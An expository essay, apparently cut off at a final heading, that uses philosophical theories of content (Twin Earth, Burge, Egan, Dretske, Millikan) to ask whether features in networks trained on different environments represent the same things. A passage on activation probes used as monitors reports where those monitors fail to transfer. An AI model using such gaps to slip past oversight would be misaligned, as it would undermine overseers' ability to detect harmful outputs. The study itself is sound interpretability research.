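# Whether Neural Networks Trained in Different Environments Represent the Same Things

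## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers and produces an output. Engineers specify how the network learns, but not what the numbers in the middle come to stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internal activity. Its researchers often find patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as curves or dogs' heads, and they find similar-looking patterns in different networks. This raises the question of whether patterns in two networks represent the same thing when they respond to the same inputs, which is harder to answer than it looks.

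Suppose, hypothetically, that two image networks, A and B, learn from photographs of walls. Each develops a feature, which is a pattern of internal activity that responds to some kind of input. In both networks, the feature responds to thin dark lines. A network's training environment is the part of the world, with its regularities, that produced its training data. In A's training environment, 98% of thin dark lines were shadows, such as those of overhead cables, and 2% were cracks. In B's, the proportions were reversed. A thin shadow and a hairline crack can look alike in a photograph, and each feature responds equally strongly to both.

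The two features' responses rise and fall together over any set of photographs, which suggests that they represent the same thing, but the difference between the walls is a reason to deny it. The answer affects which network counts as mistaken when both are shown a photograph of a crack. If A's feature represents shadows and B's represents cracks, then A is wrong and B is right, even though the two features are equally active. If both represent thin dark lines, neither is wrong. The case adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Tyler Burge, which Farkas (2003) retells in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* as part of a dispute over whether content depends on the outside world.

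### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, a distinction the word "representation" can obscure. The vehicle is the internal pattern that does the representing. The content is what that pattern represents, correctly or incorrectly. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. Whether a representation is correct depends on both its content and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that a belief that today is sunny might have a different truth value if it were instead a belief that today is hot.

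Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle and what it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features and that early layers contain them, which makes a feature part of the network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise dog-related features such as heads, and here the feature belongs to the picture or the dog. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red, but sometimes for directions inside the network. The internal sense also varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the components of circuits among the things called features. Using "feature" only for the vehicle avoids this confusion, because we can then say that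 A and B each have a feature without settling what it represents.

Some definitions settle that further question too early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activity that goes with a concept, and whose activation predicts the concept's presence or expression and has a causal bearing on it. This works well when everyone agrees which concept is at issue, but it does not pick out a single concept for the walls, because in A's environment the feature predicts shadows very well and thin dark lines at least as well.

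Machine-learning researchers often use "represent" loosely, for any activity between input and output, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of the loosest notion, on which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would then represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all at once. This notion also leaves no room for error, because a state that correlates with two things represents both. Stricter notions require that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages could use, or that those stages actually use it. Calling A's feature mistaken about a crack therefore assumes a notion stricter than correlation.

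*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two lines of research: finding out which contents a network represents, and finding out which internal patterns carry them. Two networks could carry the same content in quite different patterns, or different contents in closely matching patterns, as A and B do on one reading.

### How researchers find and test features

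For each input x, a layer with d units produces d numbers, called activations. Together they form a vector h(x), which is a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. A feature is usually a direction in that space, represented by another list of d numbers, φ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives how strongly the feature is active. For example, in a layer with three units, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activations (2, 1, 5) give 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. With activations of (0, 0, 5), the result is 0. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the direction the "feature vector" and the resulting number, which changes from input to input, the "feature activation".

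Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis, which claims that directions are the right unit, has held up only in part. Barez and colleagues cite successes in reading and steering networks along single directions, but also representations that no single direction captures, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Comparing a direction in A with one in B entry by entry would reveal nothing, because each network has its own activation space and the axes of the two spaces have no fixed correspondence.

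A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations h(x) for inputs x with known labels, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h(x) + b is high for one label and low for the other. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect shadows, using photographs from A's environment, some of bare walls and some of walls with lines. The probe could score well by reading the thin-line feature alone, because 98 of every 100 lines there are shadows. A good score means that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but Baker and colleagues stress that it cannot establish whether the network uses that information.

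A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum, h(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, in which each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary and only a few of the coefficients f differ from zero for any one input. Someone then labels each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In the walls example, this procedure would probably yield "shadow" for A and "crack" for B, even if the two features respond alike, because of what each collection mostly contains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that these features are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity, and Williams and colleagues note that an experimenter's choices can produce fewer, coarser features or more, finer ones, with no principled basis for preferring either.

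In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal activation and observes what changes downstream. The simplest kind adds a multiple of the feature's direction φ to the activations, giving h(x) + αφ, or removes their component along φ. Suppose that adding A's direction while A processes a bare wall shifts its estimate of where the light comes from, and that adding B's direction raises B's estimate of structural damage. The two features would respond to the same pictures but affect different estimates, and a researcher who looked only at what activates them would miss the difference. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that some features may concern the network's upcoming output rather than its input. An intervention can also succeed without identifying everything responsible for a behaviour. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or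 away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the model may carry refusal too.

### Distal, proximal and internal content

The things A's feature might represent lie at different points between the wall and the network. Distal content concerns things in the world that cause the input, such as a shadow on a wall. Proximal content concerns the input itself, in this case a pattern of dark pixels. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the contrast with an animal's perception of a snake, which might be about the snake or about a snake-shaped impression on the retina. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perceptual content is distal and asks what could make it so. The claim that an image network's content is distal needs an argument.

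Internal content is content fixed by the network's own structure and computation, regardless of its environment. Philosophers call it narrow content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) describes its existence as controversial.

| Proposed content | A's feature | B's feature | Both active on a photograph of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal, the usual cause in training | Shadow on a wall | Crack in a wall | A wrong, B right |
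| Distal, a broader class | Dark line on a wall, shadow or crack | The same | Both right |
| Proximal | Thin dark line in the image | The same | Both right |
| Internal | Whatever A's own computation fixes | The same, if B's computation matches A's | Depends on how one spells the content out |

The table's second row matters because the two networks' features can have the same distal content. Both features could be about walls, if that content is broad enough to cover both causes.

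Proximal and internal content are easy to confuse in this example, because either could be the same in A and B. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, discusses a case from the philosopher Martin Davies that distinguishes them. A component of one creature's visual system, the "visex", computes the surface structure of objects from small differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component of another creature's auditory system, the "audex", computes properties of sounds. If the two were swapped, neither creature's behaviour nor its internal workings would change. Any internal content would therefore be the same in both components, but their proximal content would differ because one receives input from light and the other from sound. Egan sees no need for internal content here. On her account, the visex and the audex perform the same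 computation, which is given content when a theorist interprets it in relation to a particular environment.

Choosing among the rows takes a theory of what fixes content, and the rival theories place it at different points in the causal chain.

### Three situations

A and B are two networks trained in different environments. Nearly everything about them may differ, including their weights, their directions and what their later layers do. We have to establish that A's line feature and B's line feature are counterparts before we can ask whether they have the same content.

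A single network can instead receive inputs from several sources, where a source is a language, medium, collection or setting. Suppose a hypothetical network C learns from A's and B's photographs together, with equal numbers of lines from each, so that half of its thin dark lines are shadows and half are cracks. If one feature responds to lines from both collections, there is no second feature to match it with, and the direction and the later layers that use it are the same for both. It is still an open question whether the feature represents one thing throughout, or whether C treats lines from the two collections differently, perhaps by combining the line feature with some sign of where the photograph came from. The same question arises for a language model that processes text about the same subject in English and in French.

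A network can also move to a new environment after training. Suppose A's weights are frozen and its camera is pointed at B's walls. A responds to any given photograph exactly as before, and only the causes of the lines have changed. If training gave the feature the content "shadow" and that content does not change, the feature is now wrong about 98 of every 100 lines, but if its content was "thin dark line", it is still right about all of them. If A kept learning from B's walls, its weights would start to change too, and a later difference in its responses could come from changes in the network, the environment or both.

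People who work with neural networks label features, fit probes to them, and run some of the probes as monitors, which check a network's activations during use and can raise an alarm. They then rely on these labels and probes in other settings. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that linear probes suit this work because they take almost no compute to run and need only tens to hundreds of labelled examples. It also found that how well the probes carry over depends on the concept. For detecting high-stakes situations, training examples from some kinds of conversation could almost fully replace examples from others. They were less effective substitutes for detecting harmful replies, and least effective for detecting whether the assistant had followed the user's instruction.

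Results elsewhere are just as uneven. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled with very long inputs and with conversations of many turns. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another, using the same language model. Standard probes scored 63.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while probes that described each activation by its relation to a set of reference inputs scored 75.3. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a probe that was fitted once and then frozen, which detected errors where a language model mixed up which item in its prompt belonged with which. The probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting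 text or the amount of interference changed, and on five of the six when two of these changed at once.

Scores like these do not show whether a feature's content has changed. Suppose A is tested on B's walls with the same shadow probe. The probe labels every thin dark line a shadow, so its accuracy on these lines falls from 98% to 2%, even though the feature it reads responds to lines just as it did before. Accuracy falls because few of the thin dark lines on B's walls are shadows, and it would fall by the same amount whether A's feature had represented shadows all along or only lines.

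## Whether sameness of content depends on the outside world

Anyone comparing A's feature with B's must first decide which kind of content to compare, and measuring the two networks can't settle that choice. Philosophers have argued over it for about fifty years. Externalists hold that what a state represents depends partly on its owner's surroundings, so two exact duplicates in different places can represent different things. Internalists hold that exact duplicates must represent the same things.

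### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except for the liquid in its lakes and rivers. The inhabitants call it "water", and it seems the same as water, but it is a different compound, XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate on Twin Earth. Oscar uses "water" to refer to H₂O, while his duplicate uses it to refer to XYZ. Since the two men are the same inside, the difference in what they refer to must come from outside them.

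Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words, and Burge extended it to thoughts. He argued that someone who has never had any contact with water, direct or through other people, does not have thoughts about water, even if he is physically just like someone who does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, most such arguments start with physically identical individuals in different surroundings. The philosopher then argues that one has a thought the other lacks, and concludes that internal facts do not determine all content.

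Oscar's counterpart could not really match him molecule for molecule, because brains consist largely of water. Egan (1991) remarks in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* that the literature ignores this detail. Neural networks can be duplicated more exactly. Suppose engineers start two networks with the same weights and train them, in the same order and with no random variation, on two collections of photographs that match pixel for pixel. The lines in one collection mostly show shadows, like those on A's walls, and the lines in the other mostly show cracks, like those on B's. Training is arithmetic on pixel values and any labels, which we can suppose also match, so the two networks end up with exactly the same weights.

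A and B are less alike than these twin networks, since their later layers may use the line features differently. Twin Earth arguments apply directly to the twins, but they apply to A and B only if we set aside their other differences, which matter.

### Burge's argument from vision

Putnam's example concerns a word that people learn from one another. Burge's "Individualism and Psychology" (1986) is closer to the case of an image network because it draws on David Marr's computational theory of vision, published in 1982. Marr wanted to explain how a visual system recovers three-dimensional shape from two-dimensional images. An early step finds abrupt changes in light intensity by computing ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image as an array of intensities, G blurs it, and ∇² measures how quickly the slope of the intensity changes. The abrupt changes are located where the result changes sign.

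The idea works on a single row of pixels if we leave out the blurring. A thin dark line on a bright wall might produce the intensities 9, 9, 3, 9, 9. For each of the three middle pixels, we add the values of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own value, which gives −6, 12 and −6. The sign changes on each side of the dark pixel, which locates the two borders of the line. The results would be the same whether a shadow or a crack had darkened the pixel.

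Marr cited facts about the outside world to explain why such procedures succeed. For example, his theory has several filters of different sizes, and he took agreement among them as a sign of a single external cause. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, traces this to Marr's assumption that the causes of intensity changes, such as shadows, creases and surface boundaries, are localised in space rather than spread out like waves.

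Burge took this reliance on the environment to show that, in the theory, the content of a visual state depends on things outside the person. As Egan reconstructs his argument, the theory classifies visual states partly by the information they carry about the physical conditions that normally cause them. If those conditions had regularly been different, the same states would have carried different information. We can imagine such a change in conditions without any change in the person's eyes or nervous system. The theory would then assign different contents to the visual states of two internally identical people.

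Burge illustrated this argument with shadows and cracks, and he used them again in another paper from the same year, which is the version Farkas follows. In her retelling, a perceiver she calls Sebastian looks at small shadows on a gently coloured surface and occasionally mistakes a similar-looking crack for a shadow. He never distinguishes the two, and he has no disposition to do so by touch or in any other way. In a second situation, peculiar optical effects prevent any visible shadows, and a crack stimulates Sebastian's eyes on every occasion when a shadow did in the first. According to Burge, Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in the first situation and the concept of a crack in the second.

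Burge derived this from three premises about perception rather than appealing to an intuition that everyone must share. The first is that perception concerns things that exist independently of the mind. The second is that some perceptual states represent these things as what they are, and not merely as whatever causes the experience. The third is that such states get their content partly from the way their instances interact with the things represented. His externalism also no longer depends on the example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that an argument from 2010 has replaced it as the main support for his view of perception. According to this argument, a state can represent the environment through the senses only if there are causal relations between the individual and that environment.

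The encyclopedia also reports that few philosophers now reject his general thesis. Accepting it doesn't settle the case of the walls, because externalism implies only that content can vary with the surroundings, not that every difference in the surroundings changes it. An externalist could accept that A's feature needs contact with walls to represent anything about them, and still hold that both features represent dark lines on walls.

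Francescotti finds a gap in the argument from Marr, since a theorist can use facts about the environment to work out what a state represents without holding that those facts make it the state it is. Interpretability arguments can have the same gap. A researcher who labels A's feature "shadow" because of the photographs that activate it has used A's environment as evidence about the feature's content, but needs a further argument to show that the environment fixed that content.

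### One content for shadows and cracks

Gabriel Segal replied in "Seeing What Is Not There" (1989) that Sebastian's state has the same content in both situations, and that this content covers both shadows and cracks, which Segal called "crackdows". On this view, Sebastian makes no mistake when he responds to a crack in the first situation, because a crack is a crackdow. Farkas adds that the concept need not mean "shadow or crack", any more than "horse" means "stallion, mare or gelding". Segal's content is internal in the sense that duplicates must share it, but it is still about things outside Sebastian, on the wall.

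Farkas supports the reply with a case in which we ourselves fail to notice a difference. Suppose one person learns the concept of a crack from cracks no more than half a centimetre deep, and another learns it from cracks between half a centimetre and one centimetre deep. Neither can reliably tell the two kinds apart, and neither cares to. It would be odd to conclude that they have different concepts and that the first person would be wrong to call a deeper one a crack. The cracks someone learned from might also all have been young, or cold. If every property those cracks happened to share became part of the concept, people's concepts would be restricted in ways they could never detect.

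This is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to work out what a feature represents from its training data. If A's feature represents shadows because 98% of the lines were shadows, an externalist must explain why it does not represent shadows of overhead cables, or shadows at midday, if most of the photographs also had that in common. The explanation must give a reason to count the difference between shadows and cracks but ignore the others. Farkas grants that serious externalists reject the crude theory that a state represents whatever causes it, but she suspects that Burge's example relies on something close to that theory.

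One way to narrow the options is to look at what the perceiver would distinguish. When someone points at an animal and says "duck", the word could name ducks, birds or that particular duck. To decide which, Barry Loewer and Georges Rey, whom Farkas quotes, appeal to what else the person would and would not call "duck". Applied to the walls, this test supports Segal, since neither feature distinguishes shadows from cracks. Other externalists appeal to what a state is for, an approach called teleosemantics.

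Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, defends Burge by arguing that overly broad contents make error impossible. A frog's visual state might respond to both flies and small pellets. If its content is "fly or pellet", the frog is right when it snaps at a pellet, and adding anything else that triggers the state to the content would make those responses correct too. On Burge's account, the content comes from past interactions in the environment where the perceptual system developed, and those interactions set a standard that later states can fail to meet. Altschul argues that contents that rule out error are incompatible with such a standard.

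"Crackdow" covers only shadows and cracks, so a perceiver who took a pencil line on the wall for a crackdow would be mistaken. But a pencil line could look the same too, so Segal needs a reason to include cracks and exclude pencil lines. Egan expects that a content shared across all possible environments would need a clause for every normal cause that any of them might contain. She doubts that such a content could explain anything in the later stages of vision that a property of the image would not explain equally well. If she is right, a broad content about walls is likely to turn out to be a proximal one about pixels, or no content at all.

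Human vision suggests when a narrower content would be reasonable. The edge of a shadow on a page and the edge of an ink stain both produce a step in brightness on the retina. Altschul describes cues that help the visual system tell them apart. For example, a fuzzy edge suggests a change in illumination, and so does a change in light intensity of more than ten to one. A spotlight with unusually sharp edges can therefore make a pavement look as though its material changes. We have good reason to call this an error, because the visual system treats changes of light and changes of material differently in most other cases. A's line feature is equally active for shadows and cracks, so we have no comparable reason to call its response to either one an error. If a later layer of A combined this feature with one for soft edges, there would be a much better case that the combination represents shadows,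 but not that the line feature does.

### Egan's alternative

Burge and Segal both assume that a computational theory of vision classifies states by what they represent. Egan denies this, so she does not have to choose between the contents they assign. She distinguishes two mappings. The first takes a device's physical states to the symbols or numbers it computes with. The second, which she calls the interpretation function, takes those symbols or numbers to things in some domain, such as depths and surfaces. She holds that only the first belongs to the computational theory itself, and that the second resembles a model in physics, such as James Clerk Maxwell's representation of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes.

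Suppose Marr's theory correctly describes a person's vision, and she moves to an environment where, by Burge's standards, her visual states would have different contents. Egan finds it implausible that the theory would stop being true of her, since her visual system would have the same nerve cells and compute the same functions by the same procedures. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) considers a device much like the visex, which computes depth by comparing the two eyes' images. If light travelled along bent paths, the device would still fit the same mathematical description, since it would produce the same numbers from the same inputs, but it would be wrong to describe it as computing depth, because the numbers would no longer correspond to depth.

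Content still has a role in explanation on this account. Theorists of vision want to know how a system recovers the shapes of things from flat images, and formulas don't explain this until someone interprets the numbers in them as depths and surfaces. Egan therefore expects useful interpretations to mention the environment, and to differ between duplicates in different surroundings. She accepts that a device will have more than one possible interpretation. A visual system might, by coincidence, also be interpreted as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets, but this does not worry Egan, because baseball is irrelevant to what the theorist set out to explain. An interpretation must also fit the device fairly directly, and the device's states must vary with the things that the theorist assigns to them.

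This treatment suits the twin networks because they compute the same function from pixels to activations. Someone explaining how one network works on walls full of shadows has reason to describe its feature in terms of shadows, while someone studying the other has reason to mention cracks instead. The two descriptions do not conflict, because neither adds a fact about the mechanism.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a theory confined to non-semantic states cannot explain why a person comes to perceive something, which much of psychology sets out to explain. Egan replies that the formal theory can explain this when combined with an interpretation and some assumptions about the normal environment. In *A Clearer Vision*, Lawrence Shapiro objects that she treats the goals of one level of computational psychology, the one concerned with step-by-step procedures, as the goals of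 the whole field. Marr also described a higher level, at which the theorist states what the system computes and why. Shapiro argues that explanations at this level are essential, that they concern what visual states represent, and that they depend on the environment.

Egan's best evidence comes from the same level of Marr's theory. Marr described what the retina does by giving the formula for the filter, and he called this an adequate description from an information-processing point of view. He also warned against treating the "edges" and "bars" of early vision as edges and bars in the world. The dispute over how to read him is still not fully settled. *Content Computation and Externalism* lists Burge, Patricia Kitcher, Martin Davies and Shapiro as holding that visual content in Marr's theory depends on the environment, and Segal and Peter Morton as holding that it does not. According to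 the paper, the majority view is that computational theories do not classify states by content at all.

Much of this does not apply to networks A and B. Marr's readers could argue about what his written theory says, but nobody wrote a theory of A's line feature before training produced it, so the researcher has to supply both the higher-level description and the mechanism. Egan's constraints rule out describing the feature as a record of baseball scores, but they allow both "shadow" and "thin dark line", since A's feature tracks both on A's own walls. The choice depends on which of A's abilities the researcher wants to explain. Critics may find this too permissive, because whether A is mistaken about a crack would depend partly on whether the researcher is interested in shadows.

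### What each view implies for A and B

Burge's theory concerns animals, so applying it to a network requires an extra assumption. Altschul explains that the interactions that fix perceptual content are those connected with an animal's needs and activities, such as eating, navigating and fleeing. Nothing in the description of A so far gives it needs. The verdict attributed to Burge below therefore assumes that training can fix a network's content as the home environment fixes an animal's, which he might well reject.

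| View | Twin networks, with identical weights | A and B | Both features active on a photograph of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge's, extended to networks | Different contents: shadow and crack | Different contents | A wrong, B right |
| Segal's | One shared content, covering both | Shared, unless a difference in later layers gives a reason to divide it | Both right |
| Egan's | Same function, with an interpretation suited to each environment | Line features compute alike, though the networks as wholes may not | Depends on the task used to interpret each network |

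We can predict what a network will do without appealing to external content. The weights and the pixels of a photograph determine the network's output, so knowing whether a shadow or a crack caused the dark pixels does not improve the prediction. Egan takes a similar example from the philosopher Brian Loar, about a diarist who is considering a swim. We can predict her behaviour from how she thinks of the liquid in front of her, without knowing whether it is H₂O or XYZ.

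Loar also shows that internal content can draw finer distinctions than external content. Paul, an English speaker, believes he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears of "arthrite", does not realise it is French for arthritis, and comes to believe he has that too. Both beliefs are about the same disease, but they have different effects. If Paul believes that arthritis in the ankles should be treated with aspirin, only the belief he would express with the word "arthritis" will lead him to take some.

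The same can happen with A and B if, as before, A's feature affects its estimate of where the light comes from and B's affects its estimate of structural damage. This difference is inside the networks, so an internalist who ties content to what a state does can count it as a difference in content. Finding that A and B represent different things therefore does not necessarily support externalism. Isolating the environment's contribution requires something like the twin networks, whose later layers also match.

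If A treats every thin dark line as a shadow when it estimates the direction of the light, its assumption is nearly always true on the walls in its own environment and nearly always false on the walls in B's. A computes the same function in both places, so to explain why it succeeds more often in its own environment, we have to mention what causes the lines as well as the function.

It is less clear whether we should include that cause in the feature's content. Jerry Fodor argued that psychology should classify states by their causal powers, and he mocked classifying them by their surroundings. In his example, every particle in the universe is an H-particle when a certain coin lies heads up and a T-particle when it lies tails up. Turning the coin over reclassifies every particle but explains nothing. Egan replies that this classification is useless because it explains nothing new, not because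 it depends on something external. By that test, "shadow" is a better label than "H-particle", because the prevalence of shadows helps explain why A's estimates tend to be right at home.

But another of Egan's examples limits what this shows. Two physically identical answering machines produce the same sounds, but callers hear "I love you" from the one that belongs to a single person and the hotel's name from the one that belongs to the Isle of View Hotel. The messages differ because the contexts differ, so we don't need to suppose that the machines' internal states differ. Similarly, we can explain A's success by describing its computation and its walls separately. A's success gives us a reason to mention the environment, but we don't have to include the environment in the feature's content.

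The choice of content matters most for judging error, because error requires a standard. The computed function supplies a minimal standard, by which a device that should turn 9, 9, 3, 9, 9 into −6, 12, −6 has malfunctioned if it returns anything else. A's response to a photograph of a crack is not a malfunction in this sense. Under Segal's content, A responds correctly to cracks and shadows but might respond incorrectly to a pencil line. A is wrong about the crack only if the content is restricted to shadows, and the proportion of shadows in A's training photographs does not establish that restriction. Those photographs also linked the feature to dark pixels, to dark lines on walls and to whatever cast the shadows, so anyone who says that causes fix content still has to say which of these causes counts.

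## Which point in the causal chain a feature represents

Suppose distal content is what matters, so A's feature represents something on the wall. Something darkens a strip of the wall, the strip sends less light to the camera, the camera records dark pixels, and the network's early layers turn the pixels into activity. A theory of content has to specify which link in this causal chain the feature represents, and which class of things at that link. Correlations between the feature and the world don't determine either the link or the class.

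### Cows at night and cow-shaped images

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Anything that seems to trigger the state by mistake then counts as part of what it represents, so the state never misrepresents, as in Altschul's example of the frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, philosophers often call this the disjunction problem, because the resulting contents contain an "or".

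*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between two speakers, John and Steve, applies the problem to interpretability. They imagine a network with an activation vector for horses that also activates on a picture of a cow at night. The vector might represent horses and misfire on the cow, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at night". John points out that most interpretability methods look for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved. A horse vector that sometimes misfires would fail this test, and a researcher could easily conclude that it has several unrelated meanings.

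The distality problem is about which link in the causal chain a state represents, for example, whether it represents a cow or a cow-shaped image on the retina. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Justin Garson distinguishes this problem from a dispute about certain cells in a toad's midbrain that respond to worms. Philosophers disagree about whether these cells represent a worm, something edible, or a small elongated object moving along its own length. All three answers concern the thing in front of the toad. The distality problem is to explain why the cells represent that thing and not an image on the toad's retina.

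We can't determine what a feature represents by choosing whatever correlates with it most strongly. A network receives only pixels, so some pattern of pixels will always match a feature's activity perfectly, and by this rule every feature would represent pixels rather than things in the scene. The rule also wouldn't explain errors. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism goggles who at first reaches to the left of objects on her right, although her internal states carry as much information about the visual stimulus as anyone else's.

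### Dretske and the learning of new signs

In Fred Dretske's account, a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is 1. Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense. To allow for false representation, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

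He tested this idea against the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they have misrepresented where it is. If their function is to indicate local magnetic north, they have represented it correctly. Natural selection doesn't determine which function the magnets have, because they indicate the sediment by indicating magnetic north.

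Dretske's answer was to require more than one way to detect the same thing. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. If both can produce the same internal state, that state isn't about either one in particular, and the snake is their obvious common cause. The rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, so the content can't be a fixed list of sensations like "snake-like sight or snake-like sound."

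According to the encyclopedia entry, Dretske's learning requirement seems to imply that innate perceptual systems have no distal content, and he later appeared to drop it as a general requirement. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has a suitable causal and functional organisation, which is part of what the theory was meant to explain.

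In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) presents Dretske with a dilemma. If indication requires perfect correlation during learning, the content is definite, but error can occur only outside the learning environment, even though real learners make mistakes while they learn. If indication allows weaker correlations, such mistakes are possible, but a state will correlate to some degree with many things. For example, a state that guides a bird's feeding might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey, and a small dark moving speck.

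When A's feature is active, the probability of a shadow is 0.98, so on the strict version the feature doesn't indicate shadows. It does indicate dark lines on walls and the matching patterns of pixels, and so does B's. A weaker version would allow "shadow" for A and "crack" for B, but it would give no reason to prefer them to "dark line".

Dretske's appeal to learning fits a network best while it is still in training. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and these adjustments can connect new patterns of pixels to an existing feature. Once engineers freeze the weights, no new connections form. A complete list of the images that activate the feature then exists in principle, because a digital image has a finite number of pixels and each pixel has a finite number of possible values. Garson could reply that content depends on the function of the mechanism that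 recruits new signs, and that the mechanism can keep this function after it stops recruiting them.

### Selected functions

Teleosemantic theories usually define a thing's function by its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts spread, so only the pumping is its function. John suggests that, in the same way, a network's vector represents horses if training optimised it to be active exactly when horses are present, even if the optimisation was imperfect. To learn what a vector represents, a researcher would then have to study the selection pressures during training as well as the finished network.

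Ruth Millikan's version distinguishes the system that produces a representation from the system that uses it, which she calls the consumer. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the consumer is the prey-catching system, which responds by shooting out the tongue. The prey-catching system survived and spread among the frog's ancestors because it supplied food. The signal's content is whatever the signal had to correspond to for that system to supply food in its usual way, which is frog food. This rules out retinal images and reflected light, which cannot feed a frog, and so also deals with the distality problem.

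In a network, the later layers are the consumer, and a fall in the loss takes the place of a meal. Suppose A's loss compares A's estimate of the light's direction with a direction measured at the wall. The line feature helped reduce the loss when the line was a shadow, since a crack gives little information about the light's direction. On Millikan's rule, A's feature therefore represents shadows. If B's loss compares B's estimate of structural damage with an engineer's inspection, B's feature represents cracks.

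Now suppose that both networks learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs, and that the loss compared their guesses with the missing pixels. The causes of the lines would affect the loss only through the pixels. Under Millikan's rule, pixels would then play the role for the network that food plays for the frog, so both features would have proximal content. Even a theorist who thinks training history determines content therefore can't settle the question from the photographs alone.

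Critics have objected that frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from catching a fly, and needed the fly to be free of infection. Millikan's defenders exclude oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. Millikan excludes infection because no information about it reached the frog's eyes, so the frog's visual system could not have had the function of detecting it.

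A story by Paul Pietroski is harder to answer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, but Pietroski finds it far more natural to say that the kimu see red. The same problem could arise for a network if a feature responded to one property but the loss fell because of another property that accompanied it. Experiments with deliberately confounded training data create such cases.

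Comments on the dialogue raise two further difficulties. One commenter supposes that none of his ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Selection would then never have acted against treating cows seen at night as horses, so it is hard to see how past selection could make this response a malfunction. Another points out that training puts pressure on the whole network, but not necessarily on each component. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in the right arrangement. This is a problem for Millikan's rule, which requires the feature itself to have made an identifiable contribution.

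Karen Neander looked at the producer instead. On her theory, a state represents C if some mechanism has the function of producing the state in response to C. She gives the toad's cells the content "small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis", which describes visible properties but not nutrition. But the mechanism also has the function of responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, so she needed another rule to exclude them. She pointed out that such an image carries information about the worm but not the reverse, and she chose the worm because it is the more distal.

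Schulte objected that this rule can go too far along the causal chain. Suppose an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so Neander's rule makes the toad's state represent the potassium inside the insect, although she wanted perceptual content to stop at surfaces. Similarly, in the wall example, Neander would probably prefer the content "thin dark line on a wall" for both networks. But in A's environment, such a line carries information about a shadow, so her rule might make A's state represent the shadow instead.

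### Functions from learning, and Swampman

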